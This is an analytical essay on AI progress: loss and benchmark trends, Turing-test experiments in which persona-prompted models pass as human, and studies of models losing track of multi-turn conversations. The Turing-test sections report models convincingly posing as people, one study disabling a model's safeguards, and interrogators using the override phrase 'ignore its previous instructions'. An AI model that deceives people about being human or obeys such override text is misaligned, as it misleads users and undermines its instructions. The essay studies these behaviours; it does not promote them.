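It was nothing of the kind on tests of what the models could do, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning don't lower the loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and IT之家 reports the figures:

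| Model | Loss before further training | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well, yet their scores are 22 points apart, which is about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but o1 and o3 both outscored it.

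One argument for a slowdown still holds. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the training budget, so developers could multiply it many times without spending much more in total. If it starts at 1% of the budget, a tenfold increase makes the whole run only 9% more expensive. Once it takes up half, another tenfold increase makes the run more than five times as expensive. Gains from reinforcement learning should then slow to the pace at which total compute grows and algorithms improve.

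That may still happen, but in 2026 the loss started to fall again. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.9 to below 0.8 within the year. Pachocki attributes the steep drop mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, and only in small part to AI's help with the research. These figures should be read with caution because OpenAI changed how its software splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the loss, and its set of test text is small. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which thezvi thinks is possible but unlikely.

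Anthropic's results show the same trend as OpenAI's. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report on Kaplan's post, describes three unreleased Anthropic models. The latest, from November 2026, has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. According to Globaia, METR estimated that month that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but added that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

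Progress on general tests appears to have sped up in 2024 and then continued at a steady rate until at least mid-2026. There are signs that it sped up again in late 2026, but they come mainly from the companies' own measurements of models that outsiders can't test. Nothing in these figures suggests that the rate is falling.

### Uneven progress

Rates of improvement differ widely between tasks. In Epoch AI's study, three measures sped up, but the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, did not. Models get five attempts to submit working code for each WeirdML problem and cannot use outside tools. Developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on tasks like these, which may explain the steady rate, though there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics,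 where a computer can easily check answers and training can reward correct ones. Epoch AI warns that tasks without such a check may have improved less.

OpenAI's records of its own staff's work show the same unevenness on a finer scale. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Over those seven months, the odds of success nearly tripled for the shorter tasks and more than tripled for the longer ones.

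The October average combines very different success rates, including 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. By broad category, the agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. These figures come from one company, whose staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and TechRadar adds that people often had to correct work that looked finished. Communication tasks inside a research company are also quite different from conversation on the phone, so a high score on them doesn't show that a model is pleasant to talk to.

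In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the pace of improvement. Benchmarks need tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, and many real tasks can't be marked that way. Naam calculates that the length of real task OpenAI's agents could handle with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is consistent with OpenAI's own account of rapid improvement, because the rate depends on which tasks and what level of reliability are measured, and benchmark builders tend to pick the tasks on which models improve fastest.

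Some skills lag for reasons unrelated to scoring. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a benchmark, based on a complex board game, that tests whether a model improves at a task through repeated attempts. The models struggled. People learn this way in conversation all the time, as when someone finds out over a few phone calls that a new colleague hates small talk.

### Why a general index cannot settle the question about conversation

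The Epoch index consists of tests with right answers, so it doesn't measure conversational skills such as responding to bad news. A model could score higher by improving at mathematics without getting any better at conversation. The index therefore shows the pace of progress in conversation only if the two sets of skills improve together, and the use of reinforcement learning on checkable problems is a particular reason to doubt that they do.

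Much of the recent gain also came from letting models compute for longer before they answer, but people in conversation expect quick replies. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. GPT-5.5 Instant, the version for quick replies, came out twelve days later and scored 143.6, about the level of the best models in early 2025. Someone who wants a prompt answer therefore gets a model roughly a year behind the best ones, even in a text chat, where a pause of several seconds does no harm. In spoken conversation, people have only a few hundred milliseconds to reply.

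Another way to track progress is to follow the loss, since Meena's makers found that chatbots which predicted text better were also judged better at conversation. But OpenAI measures its loss on its own computer code. Pachocki chose that text because his team relies on it most, and admits that predicting code well is weak evidence of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. A loss of 0.76 on code can't be compared with Meena's 2.32 on social media chat.

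The two measures rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders. GPT-4.5 predicted text better, but o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 would be the better conversation partner if conversational skill still tracked text prediction, and o3 would be if it tracked general ability. Neither score shows which one converses better, and benchmark scores have been a weak guide to which models people take for human. Finding out would require having people talk to both.

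## Can people tell a language model from a person in a text chat?

People mostly can't tell a language model from a person in a short text chat if the model has been told what kind of person to imitate. The best evidence comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, who had people chat with GPT-4.5 and a human stranger at the same time and then say which was the human. People chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of the rounds. Jones and Bergen reported this in a 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, and added a longer experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They did not test o3, so their results can't show whether o3 or GPT-4.5 converses better.

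### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen ran the experiment with 126 undergraduates, who took part for course credit, and then repeated it with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The undergraduates were 21 years old on average, and the Prolific workers were 39. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as one of the two witnesses the interrogator questioned.

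In every round, an interrogator chatted with one human witness and one AI witness in side-by-side windows laid out like an ordinary messaging app. Neither witness could see the other's conversation. The interrogator wrote first in each window, and after that people could send only one message at a time, of up to 300 characters. The software delayed the AI's messages depending on their length, since instant replies would have revealed the AI. After five minutes, or sooner if they felt ready, interrogators had to say which witness was human, how confident they were and why. They were not told whether they were right. Most verdicts rested on very little text, since a typical conversation had eight messages and lasted just over four minutes.

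The models received one of two prompts. The short one told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied facts that a human participant would know, such as recent news, the layout of the game, and the payment or the current psychology courses. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses 557 pairs of these conversations to test automated judges, describes the character as a "chill", "nerdy" college student. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

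The table gives each system's win rate, the share of rounds in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. LLaMa-3.1-405B is a Meta model released for anyone to download.

| AI witness | Prompt | All rounds | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Short | 38% | 26% | 47% |
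| GPT-4.5 | Short | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | Short | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do no better than chance at identifying the human. Interrogators who guessed at random would let any machine pass, so the experiment included Weizenbaum's ELIZA as a check. Interrogators picked the person over ELIZA 77% of the time, so they were paying at least some attention.

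GPT-4.5 with the persona also met the harder standard of a win rate significantly above 50% in both groups. The evidence that LLaMa passed is weaker. Undergraduates picked it as the human in 49 of 108 rounds, which is compatible with a true win rate between about 36% and 55%, so they may have had some ability to spot it.

Without the slangy, introverted persona it had been told to adopt, GPT-4.5 won half as often and did not do significantly better than ELIZA. It had the same knowledge and command of English in both conditions. Bergen's explanation, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, is that the models can appear human but are worse at working out how to do so.

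### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Turing himself specified five minutes, but that leaves little time to identify a machine. Kurzweil's 2029 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor calls for two-hour interviews. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third experiment with 205 Prolific workers, in which every game lasted the full fifteen minutes and a typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona.

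Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its 150 rounds, LLaMa in 56% of 151, and ELIZA in 17% of 95. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses is only just statistically significant, but interrogators again picked both language models at least as often as they picked the people.

The extra time may have helped interrogators a little. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the fifteen-minute ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%, although either drop could be due to chance. Within the five-minute games, interrogators judged LLaMa more accurately in longer games, but ELIZA less accurately. Within the fifteen-minute games, the number of messages made no difference. These results don't show what would happen after an hour or a week of messages.

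GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5 on general tests, yet its 59% win rate is well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 reached with people from the same website. Both the model and the time limit had changed, so the drop can't be attributed to either one. LLaMa and GPT-5, released about a year apart, scored within four points of each other. A perfect imitator would score 50%, and both models are already above that, so the win rate is no longer much use for judging whether progress is steady. The stronger models of 2026 were released too late to be included in this experiment.

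### Why 54% can be worse than it looks

Jones and Bergen's earlier experiments used the two-party form, in which the interrogator talks to a single partner and says whether it is human. With a persona prompt, GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77%. These percentages are on a different scale from GPT-4.5's 73%, so comparing them doesn't show that GPT-4 had nearly matched people or that progress stopped after GPT-4o.

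In the two-party form, an interrogator can call everybody human, or nobody, so the score depends partly on how suspicious interrogators are. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that in another of Jones and Bergen's two-party experiments, the best GPT-4 prompt passed 49.7% of the time and real people passed only 66% of the time, so a machine had to reach 66% to do as well as a person. In the three-party form, the machine's and the human's win rates always add up to 100%, so a machine does as well as a person when it wins 50% of the time.

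Two-party scores can be roughly converted to three-party scores. Suppose each partner leaves an impression of humanness that varies from chat to chat along a bell curve, with the same spread for people and machines, and interrogators say "human" whenever the impression passes a fixed threshold. Rates of 66% for people and 49.7% for the machine then put the average person 0.42 standard deviations above the average machine. In the three-party form, where an interrogator compares one of each and picks whichever seems more human, the machine would win about 38% of the time, a clear loss despite its two-party score of about 50%.

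Jones and Bergen give two other reasons to expect the three-party test to be harder for machines. Interrogators can compare the machine with an actual person instead of their idea of one, and they know that exactly one partner is human. In earlier three-party tests of older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time. GPT-4o had a persona only in the two-party experiment, so its fall from 77% there to 21% in the three-party experiment cannot be attributed to the format alone.

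The largest two-party test was an online game. *Who are you?* reports that more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or one of several models playing a character. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games, but in only 60% of the games against a bot. These tests all use typing, but researchers have also run Turing tests over speech and video calls, where a voice or face can reveal the machine.

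### What interrogators looked for

Turing imagined an interrogator asking for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk about the witness's day or job in 61% of games, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, and asked whether the witness was human in 19%.

Interrogators often asked about the weather or human experiences, but these questions were among the least effective, probably because training text is full of people describing being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these messages help or whether better interrogators are more likely to send them.

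Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing style (27% of reasons), such as a typo, or the flow of the exchange (23%), such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Some reported only a gut feeling. The most reliable reasons concerned how a witness handled questions and whether it lacked knowledge, since a model has to imitate the gaps in a person's knowledge.

Mistakes and a casual tone help a model pass as a person, because a correct and well-organised answer suggests a machine. Computers have been better than people at sums for decades, and chatbots can now supply more facts than any person. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models were winning by making the kind of mistakes a person would. Similarly, some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

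Undergraduates spotted machines better than Prolific workers did, whichever strategy they used. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the undergraduates shared common ground with the human witness, a fellow student they could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. One would expect this advantage if common ground is a separate layer of conversation from wording. Even so, the undergraduates picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in 69% of rounds.

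A model can seem more human than a real person because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and chatbots write, and the model can fit their idea of a person better. It is odd to call such a model indistinguishable from people, though. An interrogator who reversed every verdict about GPT-4.5 would have been right 73% of the time, so its messages did differ visibly from people's. Jones and Bergen answer that people differ in this way too, and that in a contest between two real people one might win most of the time. They accept that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

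### Judging conversations by reading them

Most people who come across AI-written conversation online read it without taking part. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts of Turing tests to people and to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked them whether the party being questioned was human. Both the people and the models did worse than the interrogators who had held the conversations, and their overall accuracy was below chance.

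In the largest study of this kind, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks (*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). Three tasks used language: describing a picture, giving the first word that another word brings to mind, and conversing. Three used vision: naming the main colour of a picture, listing the objects in it, and moving one's gaze over it. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 automated ones said whether the answers came from a person or a machine. The tests are "Turing-like" because most judges couldn't ask questions and saw only one answer or a finished conversation.

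To summarise the results, the team used a score called imitation detectability:

*D* = ½ [*p*(H|H) + *p*(M|M)]

Here *p*(H|H) is the share of human answers that judges labelled human, and *p*(M|M) is the share of machine answers that they labelled machine. Perfect judging gives a score of 1, while guessing or labelling everything human gives 0.5.

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a preprint by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, gives results task by task. Its conversation task has 510 conversations of 24 messages each, mostly on set topics such as films, sport or music. Judges labelled 66% of the human contributions human and 47% of the machine ones machine, for a score of 0.57. Picture descriptions also scored 0.57, and word associations scored 0.53. On this measure, conversation was no harder for machines to imitate than picture descriptions, though the people in these conversations weren't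 trying to expose a machine.

Judges labelled conversations between two people human only 64% of the time. They labelled Meta's chatbot BlenderBot human 67% of the time when it talked to another copy of itself, but only 49% of the time when it talked to a person. Seeing a real person in the same conversation seems to have helped the judges, much as a second chat window helps an interrogator. Longer conversations made judges only slightly more accurate.

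Zhang and colleagues also looked at whether people can learn to tell machines from humans more accurately, which Jones and Bergen had left open. The 33 AI experts they recruited recognised machine answers more often than other judges, but were no better at recognising human ones. Telling judges after each practice trial whether they were right brought a small improvement that was not statistically significant. The objection that judges in Turing tests are untrained therefore has some support, but a short course of practice doesn't make up for the lack of training.

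When judges could question GPT-3.5 Turbo in live three-party chats, they identified it every time, sometimes because it answered an awkward question by saying it was an AI. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* describes only ten such conversations in its methods section, averaging two or three exchanges, and ten correct verdicts out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy of about 75%. The team then ran 188 trials with LLaMA-3-70B after disabling its safeguards, the training that makes a model refuse some requests. Judges no longer identified the model every time in conversations of up to eight exchanges, but their accuracy rose as the conversations got longer. Ordinary chatbots are therefore easier to identify partly because their developers choose to add safeguards.

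### Automated judges

Software can sometimes tell people from language models better than human judges can, even with less text to read. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to label single sentences from the conversations. It correctly labelled 65% of the human sentences and 67% of the machine ones, for a score of 0.66, while people who read the whole conversation scored 0.57. The comparison favours the classifier, which learned from far more labelled examples than any human judge saw. When it was trained on only as many examples as the judges had in the practice experiment, it did about as well as they did, and it did slightly worse than people on chatbots that were missing from its training.

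BlenderBot was the hardest chatbot for people to detect but the easiest for the classifier. A chatbot can therefore sound human to a reader even when its word choice contains statistical patterns that a classifier can detect.

Language models are poor judges of whether they are chatting with a person or a machine, at least without training. *When machines judge humanness* describes a test at Université Paris Cité in which seven models, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each put up to ten questions to a hidden partner, who was either one of 20 volunteers or one of the same seven models. According to Inc. Russia, each model played the partner once with a short instruction to act human and once as a 21-year-old runner who plays jazz trumpet and makes typing mistakes. The judges identified a machine in only 3 of 98 tests. In all three, the machine had the short instruction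 and gave answers that were too neat and structured. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* reports that the models' answers averaged 39 words when they played the detailed character, and the volunteers' averaged 38.

The judging models called the volunteers human in 123 of 140 tests (88%), but they also called 97% of the machines human. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, they score about 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The judges date from the first half of 2025, so newer models might do better.

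### Does imitation improve with ability?

Zhang and colleagues also found a minimal correlation between how well a system imitates people and its scores on conventional tests. If that holds for conversation, the rise in general ability since 2024 is weak evidence that chatbots have become more human-like. But the preprint's comparison covers only picture captions, for which standard scores measure how much a machine's caption overlaps with captions people wrote. The model GIT beat BLIP on those scores, but BLIP fooled more judges.

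Jones and Bergen's conversation results support the same conclusion. GPT-4o with the short prompt did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable system. GPT-5 finished only four points ahead of LLaMa-3.1-405B, although it is stronger on almost any general test. A model does need to be able to write fluently in a given style, since no prompt could have made ELIZA play a nerdy student. Among models that can do this, the persona a model adopts seems to matter more than how much it knows.

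### What does passing show?

Some critics attribute the result to the prompt and not the model. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions. ELIZA ran on a script, and a chatbot with no instructions would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. A developer could also train the persona into the model instead of prompting it. This is a good answer to the question of whether a machine can pass. But the rounds with the short prompt are a better guide to how human-like chatbots are in ordinary use, and in those rounds judges correctly picked the person nearly two times in three.

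Others object to deception as a goal. Hayes and Ford complained in 1995 that a program could pass the test only if it could "cleverly lie, cheat, and dissemble", according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 paper. They thought computers should amplify human abilities rather than mimic them. The paper also calls the test a measure of the observer's gullibility. Jones partly agrees. He told UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying for the models" and that they seem to be very good at it.

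Gullibility can't be the whole explanation, because a gullible interrogator has no reason to prefer the machine when both witnesses insist that they are human. Jones and Bergen go a little too far when they add that a model can't win by tricks such as slang alone, since it has to seem more human than half of the real people. Slang can win a direct comparison if the person in the other window happens to write carefully, and GPT-4.5 scored 37 points higher with a persona that consisted of a few paragraphs of advice about character and style.

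People have long disputed whether passing as human shows intelligence. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recounts the philosopher Ned Block's argument that a machine could produce human-like replies without any real thinking. His example was a machine that finds every reply in an enormous table. The objection matters more for claims about minds than for forecasts of what machines can say in conversation.

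A comment in *Nature* in February 2026 read the Turing test result as evidence that AI had reached human-level intelligence. There may be good evidence for that view, for instance in mathematics, but the experiment adds little, because GPT-4.5 was as intelligent in the rounds it lost as in those it won. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness and want people to weigh it alongside other evidence about intelligence. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* similarly argues that the test as Turing first conceived it now counts as passed, but that this is one piece of evidence among many.

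CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes a Policy Forum article in *Science* that rejects imitating, matching or replacing a person as a measure of progress. According to the article, researchers largely gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, but its focus on human-like intelligence still shapes arguments about artificial general intelligence. The narrower question of whether machines can converse as people do still requires some comparison with people.

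However, the results will change as people learn how chatbots write. If they come to associate lower-case slang with chatbots, the same persona prompt will fool fewer of them. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who often used chatbots, or said they knew a lot about language models, were no better at spotting them, so little of this learning had happened by then. If a later model scores lower than GPT-4.5 did, it may be because the interrogators have improved.

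## Do language models keep track of a long conversation?

Language models can usually repeat what a user told them earlier in a chat, but they use that information less well when the user gives it in pieces rather than all at once. Newer models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. Jones and Bergen's Turing tests were very unlikely to reveal the problem, because the chats were short and nobody in them had to build on what had been established earlier.

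### What a model carries from one turn to the next

With each new message, the software sends the model the conversation up to a limit called the context window. ChatGPT's first window held about 3,000 words, and many current models accept hundreds of thousands.

A model with a long context window may not use everything in it. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a database for retrieving relevant text, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

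When a conversation exceeds the model's context window, or the user comes back a week later, the software needs a shorter record. It can have a model summarise the older part and send the summary instead, but a summary loses whatever seemed minor at the time and easily turns "maybe" into "yes". Alternatively, the software can extract facts from each chat, save them, and search them whenever a new message comes in. Stored facts keep details that a summary would drop, but they can go out of date, and they help only if the search finds them. When a user asks about hotels, for example, the search may miss "we don't fly" because the wording is so different.

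### A trip in three instalments

Suppose Marta, who lives in London, asks an assistant to plan three days away in October. She hasn't mentioned who is coming, how they will travel or what they can spend. A human travel agent would ask about at least one of these before naming a city. A language model tends to answer at once, so it has to fill in the missing details with common values, such as two adults, a flight and a middling budget. It writes a full plan for Lisbon, with a hotel in the steep old quarter of Alfama.

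Marta then adds that they don't fly. The model swaps the flights for trains but keeps Lisbon, though the journey now takes more than a day each way. When she mentions that her father is coming and uses a wheelchair, it finds a hotel with a lift, still in hilly Alfama. When she says the three of them have £900 in total, it cuts a night. Each reply deals with her latest message, but none reconsiders the choice of city. After "we don't fly", a travel agent would probably have asked where she would like to go by train, and could have suggested York, which is mostly flat and about two hours from London.

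The guess persists because the model reads the plan for Lisbon before every later reply, and the plan is much longer than Marta's own messages. The software labels the plan as the assistant's but doesn't label Lisbon as a guess. The model also learned from text in which the later parts of a document usually agree with the earlier ones.

### The same task, whole and in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of spreading a task's details over several messages instead of giving them all at once. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. When the problem is split up, the user first asks, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then gives the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. Another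 language model played the user and chose which detail to reveal next, so an assistant could get a missing detail by asking a good question.

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. They report an average score of 90% when the model received the whole task at once and 65% when it came piece by piece. The percentage drop, calculated for each model and task and then averaged, was 39%. Rewording the tasks into pieces explains little of the drop, because models that got all the pieces at once in a bulleted list kept 95% of their original performance. The size of the context window doesn't explain it either, because most of the conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens.

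The team ran every task ten times to separate lost ability from lost reliability. They defined a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score, and its unreliability as the gap between that and its 10th-percentile score. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90th-percentile score dropped from 83 to 71, but its 10th-percentile score dropped from 70 to 20. So the models could mostly still do the tasks, but whether they did depended on how the early turns went.

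The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did about as badly as the others, perhaps because their replies were a third longer and longer replies contained more assumptions. Warning a model that the user would give incomplete instructions raised scores by about 1%. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message helped more, but scores were still lower than when a model got the whole task at once. The advice to users is to start a new chat and put everything in one message.

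The weakest part of the experiment is the simulated user, which supplies the next fact without saying that the previous answer was wrong. People usually take a fitting next turn as acceptance, so a person in the model's place might also conclude that the answer so far was fine. Laban and colleagues think that real users would make matters worse, since the simulated one always supplies everything the task needs. Both points seem right to me, so the experiment could either overstate or understate how badly models do with real users.

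### How much of the gap has closed?

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same six kinds of task and found that GPT-4o lost 19 points, while GPT-5.6 Luna, about two years newer, lost 14. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found no improvement. GPT-5.2 fell from above 90% to 48.5%, below the 53.6% scored by the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini. However, they used only the four tasks with a right or wrong answer, where scores start high and have further to fall. Depending on the test, newer models have closed between none and roughly 30% of the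 gap.

Users also change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations of up to seven messages in which the user twice adds a detail, twice changes one and twice moves on to a related task. By the last message, the task is always the original problem, so the original answer key still applies. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first with the whole task in one message and then through the changing conversation.

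| Model | School maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 → 83 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |

Three successive OpenAI models scored nearly the same on school maths. Their scores on software repairs improved greatly, although GPT 5.1's zero reflects its work habits more than its memory, because it kept using up its allowance of searches and commands before it finished. There were only 50 software problems, so a six-point difference is three problems.

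Scores have also risen unevenly on MultiChallenge, a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether models keep to earlier instructions and stay consistent over several turns. Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge Update* gives Gemini 3 Pro the highest score, 65.67, nearly double that of the earliest Gemini model. GPT-5.1 Thinking beat GPT-5 Thinking by only 0.22 points, and the Claude models had improved least. Models did worst at editing earlier versions of their own answers, which is what Marta's assistant failed to do. Gupta and Siegel, who wrote the update, had replaced the automated judge and reworked about 54 ambiguous tasks, so the new scores aren't exactly comparable with those published at the launch.

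In *ToolTurns* (2026), a newer Claude model, Opus 4.8, scored 74.7% on a user's opening request and 68.6% on the second follow-up. Some of that drop may come from the grading, since the automated judge couldn't see evidence the model had gathered for earlier requests. Voice systems also did worse in *SCB* (2026), where four commercial systems scored 5 to 25 points lower when a spoken problem came in pieces than when the pieces came together.

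### How often models ask

People avoid many of these errors by checking their understanding. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three ways of doing this: asking what someone meant, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging what they said. They took 100 written conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write its own version of the message. The table shows the percentage of messages of each kind.

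| | Support: people | Support: GPT-3.5 | Lessons: people | Lessons: GPT-3.5 | Appeals: people | Appeals: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 11.6 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9 | 1.1 | 16.6 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Clarifying question | 3.1 | 0 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

On average, the model was 77.5% less likely than a person to do any of these. In one lesson, a student says she is the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor", and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 instead congratulates her on the responsibility. GPT-4 did little better in the support conversations, asking clarifying questions in 0.35% of its messages.

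The gap in acknowledgements is partly due to message length. Shaikh and colleagues counted only messages that did nothing but acknowledge, and a model that writes a paragraph every time will rarely send just "I see". The clarifying questions are better evidence. People asked them in only about one in thirty messages in the support chats and the lessons, but they asked them where a wrong guess would have mattered.

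Changing the prompt was enough to raise the share of GPT-3.5's messages in the support chats that asked a follow-up question from 11% to 42%, well above the human rate. But the model still often asked at different points than the people did. Agreement on where to ask rose only from 0.12 to 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Does training on single answers reward guessing?

A common explanation for this is that developers train models mostly on plain text or single exchanges, while people use them over many turns. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) gave this explanation in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, when their committee honoured Laban and colleagues' work. Liu and colleagues add that raters tend to mark down evasive replies, so a model learns to make a plausible guess instead of asking a question.

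Shaikh and colleagues compared versions of Mistral, an open model, before and after training on people's preferences between replies. They concluded that such training makes models check their understanding less often, but their evidence is mixed. In the support chats, follow-up questions fell from 20% of messages to 16%, while acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. Clarifying questions were rare in both versions.

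Retraining provides a more direct test. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small open models in two stages. They first used example conversations in which the assistant waits, or asks for a specific missing detail, until it has enough to answer. Then they had each model solve a problem given in one message, and trained it to give the same answer, token by token, when the problem came one piece at a time. Each model thus learned from its own better answers instead of copying a stronger model.

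The training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap on school maths between problems given all at once and problems given in pieces. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, had solved 71.5% of the problems when given everything at once and 44.7% when given the pieces separately. After the training, it solved 71.7% of the problems given in pieces. Telling the models to wait, and other fixes that involved no training, barely helped and sometimes made results worse. With a small amount of extra training, the models also recovered most of their losses on database queries and on commands to other software.

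These results are evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim that better training alone can't solve the problem. They argue that the user's words leave out information that no amount of skill can recover. That is true halfway through a conversation, and it's a good reason to ask a question. But by the last message in these tests, the user has supplied all the information, and the same model can solve the task when given the same facts in a list.

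Guessing is also only part of the problem. Learning to wait and ask took Llama from 44.7% to 55.6%, well under half of the gap. The rest came from learning to combine facts scattered over several turns. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it answer the final message again. In conversations with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 51% of the failures but spoiled 15% of the successes, and the average gain across all tasks was under three points. Removing the old replies helped with commands to other software but hurt with programming, presumably because an early draft of a program is often worth keeping.

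Chen and colleagues used models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and cooperative simulated users, so their method may not work for the largest models or with people who contradict themselves. Their results do show that a model can have the ability to keep track of a conversation and fail to use it. If so, this part of common ground could improve quickly once developers train for it, and the slow progress so far is a poor guide to how hard the problem is.

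### Remembering from one session to the next

Facts from last month's chat are usually no longer in the context window, so the model depends on stored notes to recall them. *LongMemEval* (2024) tests this with questions about a history of many separate chats. The assistant has to recall details, combine them across sessions, work out when things happened, use the latest version of a fact that has changed, and say when the user never mentioned something. The commercial assistants and long-context models tested in 2024 all showed substantial drops in accuracy.

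By 2026, published scores for memory systems on this benchmark ranged from 68% to 85%, according to *Beyond Recall* (2026). An assistant at the top of that range still gets about one question in seven wrong. Scores vary with the provider, the underlying model and the version of the benchmark, so they can't be used to calculate a yearly rate of improvement.

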